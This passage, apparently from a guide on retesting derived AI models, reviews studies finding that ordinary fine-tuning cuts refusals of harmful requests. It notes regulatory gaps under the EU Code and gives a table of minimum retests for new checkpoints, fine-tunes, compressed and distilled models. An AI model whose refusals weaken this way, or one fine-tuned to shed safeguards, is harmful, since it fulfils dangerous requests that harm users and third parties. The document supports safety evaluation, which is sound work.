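Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) is the best-known early evidence. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from about 5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

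Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Abro and Tahir found drops in refusals in 2026, as did Thede and colleagues. These drops are smaller than the earlier ones, but the studies used different models and tests, so they don't establish that the problem is shrinking. All of these models are small or old compared with the leading ones of 2026.

None of this training was intended to affect safety, so a company has no obvious reason to check whether it did. A capability benchmark won't detect the change, because a model can answer science questions as well as before while refusing fewer dangerous ones. Under the EU's rules for "similarly safe or safer" models, the condition on benchmark scores covers only capabilities, and the condition on safety measures covers only differences that the company knows about. Other parts of the Code require companies to evaluate a model's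 tendencies and safeguards, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model below the compute threshold doesn't have a provider's duties. If that company doesn't choose to test refusals, it's possible that nobody will.

### Choosing what to retest

The table below covers the most common cases, and the last column gives the basis for each assumption. The choice of retest is always a matter of judgement and depends on how much harm a failure would do. "Compare item by item" refers to the six-step comparison described earlier.

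| Relation to the tested model | What you may assume | Smallest adequate retest | What should trigger a full test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, new harness or settings | The weights still support the ability, but the score may change a lot | A sample of your own tasks under the new conditions | A clear drop, or new tools that let the model do more harm | Evidence |
| Updated checkpoint under the same name | Similar average quality, but not the same answers or format | Compare the tasks you depend on item by item | Losses above the noise floor, or software that breaks | Evidence, mostly from older models |
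| Stronger successor, useful ability | It probably kept broad abilities; narrow ones are uncertain | Compare each narrow ability you depend on item by item | A large loss in any one subject | Evidence |
| Stronger successor, dangerous ability not found before | Nothing | None: do a full test | The release itself | Evidence |
| Weaker model from the same developer, dangerous ability not found in the stronger one | Probably absent, if the model is also weaker in that field | Automated tests in that field, with measures chosen beforehand | A near tie, an unexplained higher score, or wider access | Judgement |
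| Fine-tuned model, useful ability | It may have lost the ability, even if its average score rose | Compare it with its parent item by item, including tasks unrelated to the training | A loss in anything you depend on | Evidence |
| Fine-tuned model, safety behaviour | Nothing | Harmful requests it should refuse and harmless ones it should answer | Fewer refusals than the parent, or public release of the weights | Evidence, mostly from small models |
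| Fine-tuned model, dangerous ability not found before | Nothing, especially if the training data were related to the danger | Automated tests in that field, with refusals removed as far as possible | Any rise above the parent's score | Judgement |
| Compressed copy | Nearly the same average after mild compression, but different answers to some questions | Rerun any answers you have already checked | A drop in every subject, which may also be a software fault | Evidence |
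| Distilled copy | Only that it learned some of what its teacher's outputs covered | Test each ability you depend on | Use on tasks unlike those in its training data | Judgement, with some evidence |
| Another developer's model with a similar overall score | Roughly similar average performance, but not the same strengths | Test each ability you depend on in your own harness | Any use where a failure would be serious | Evidence |
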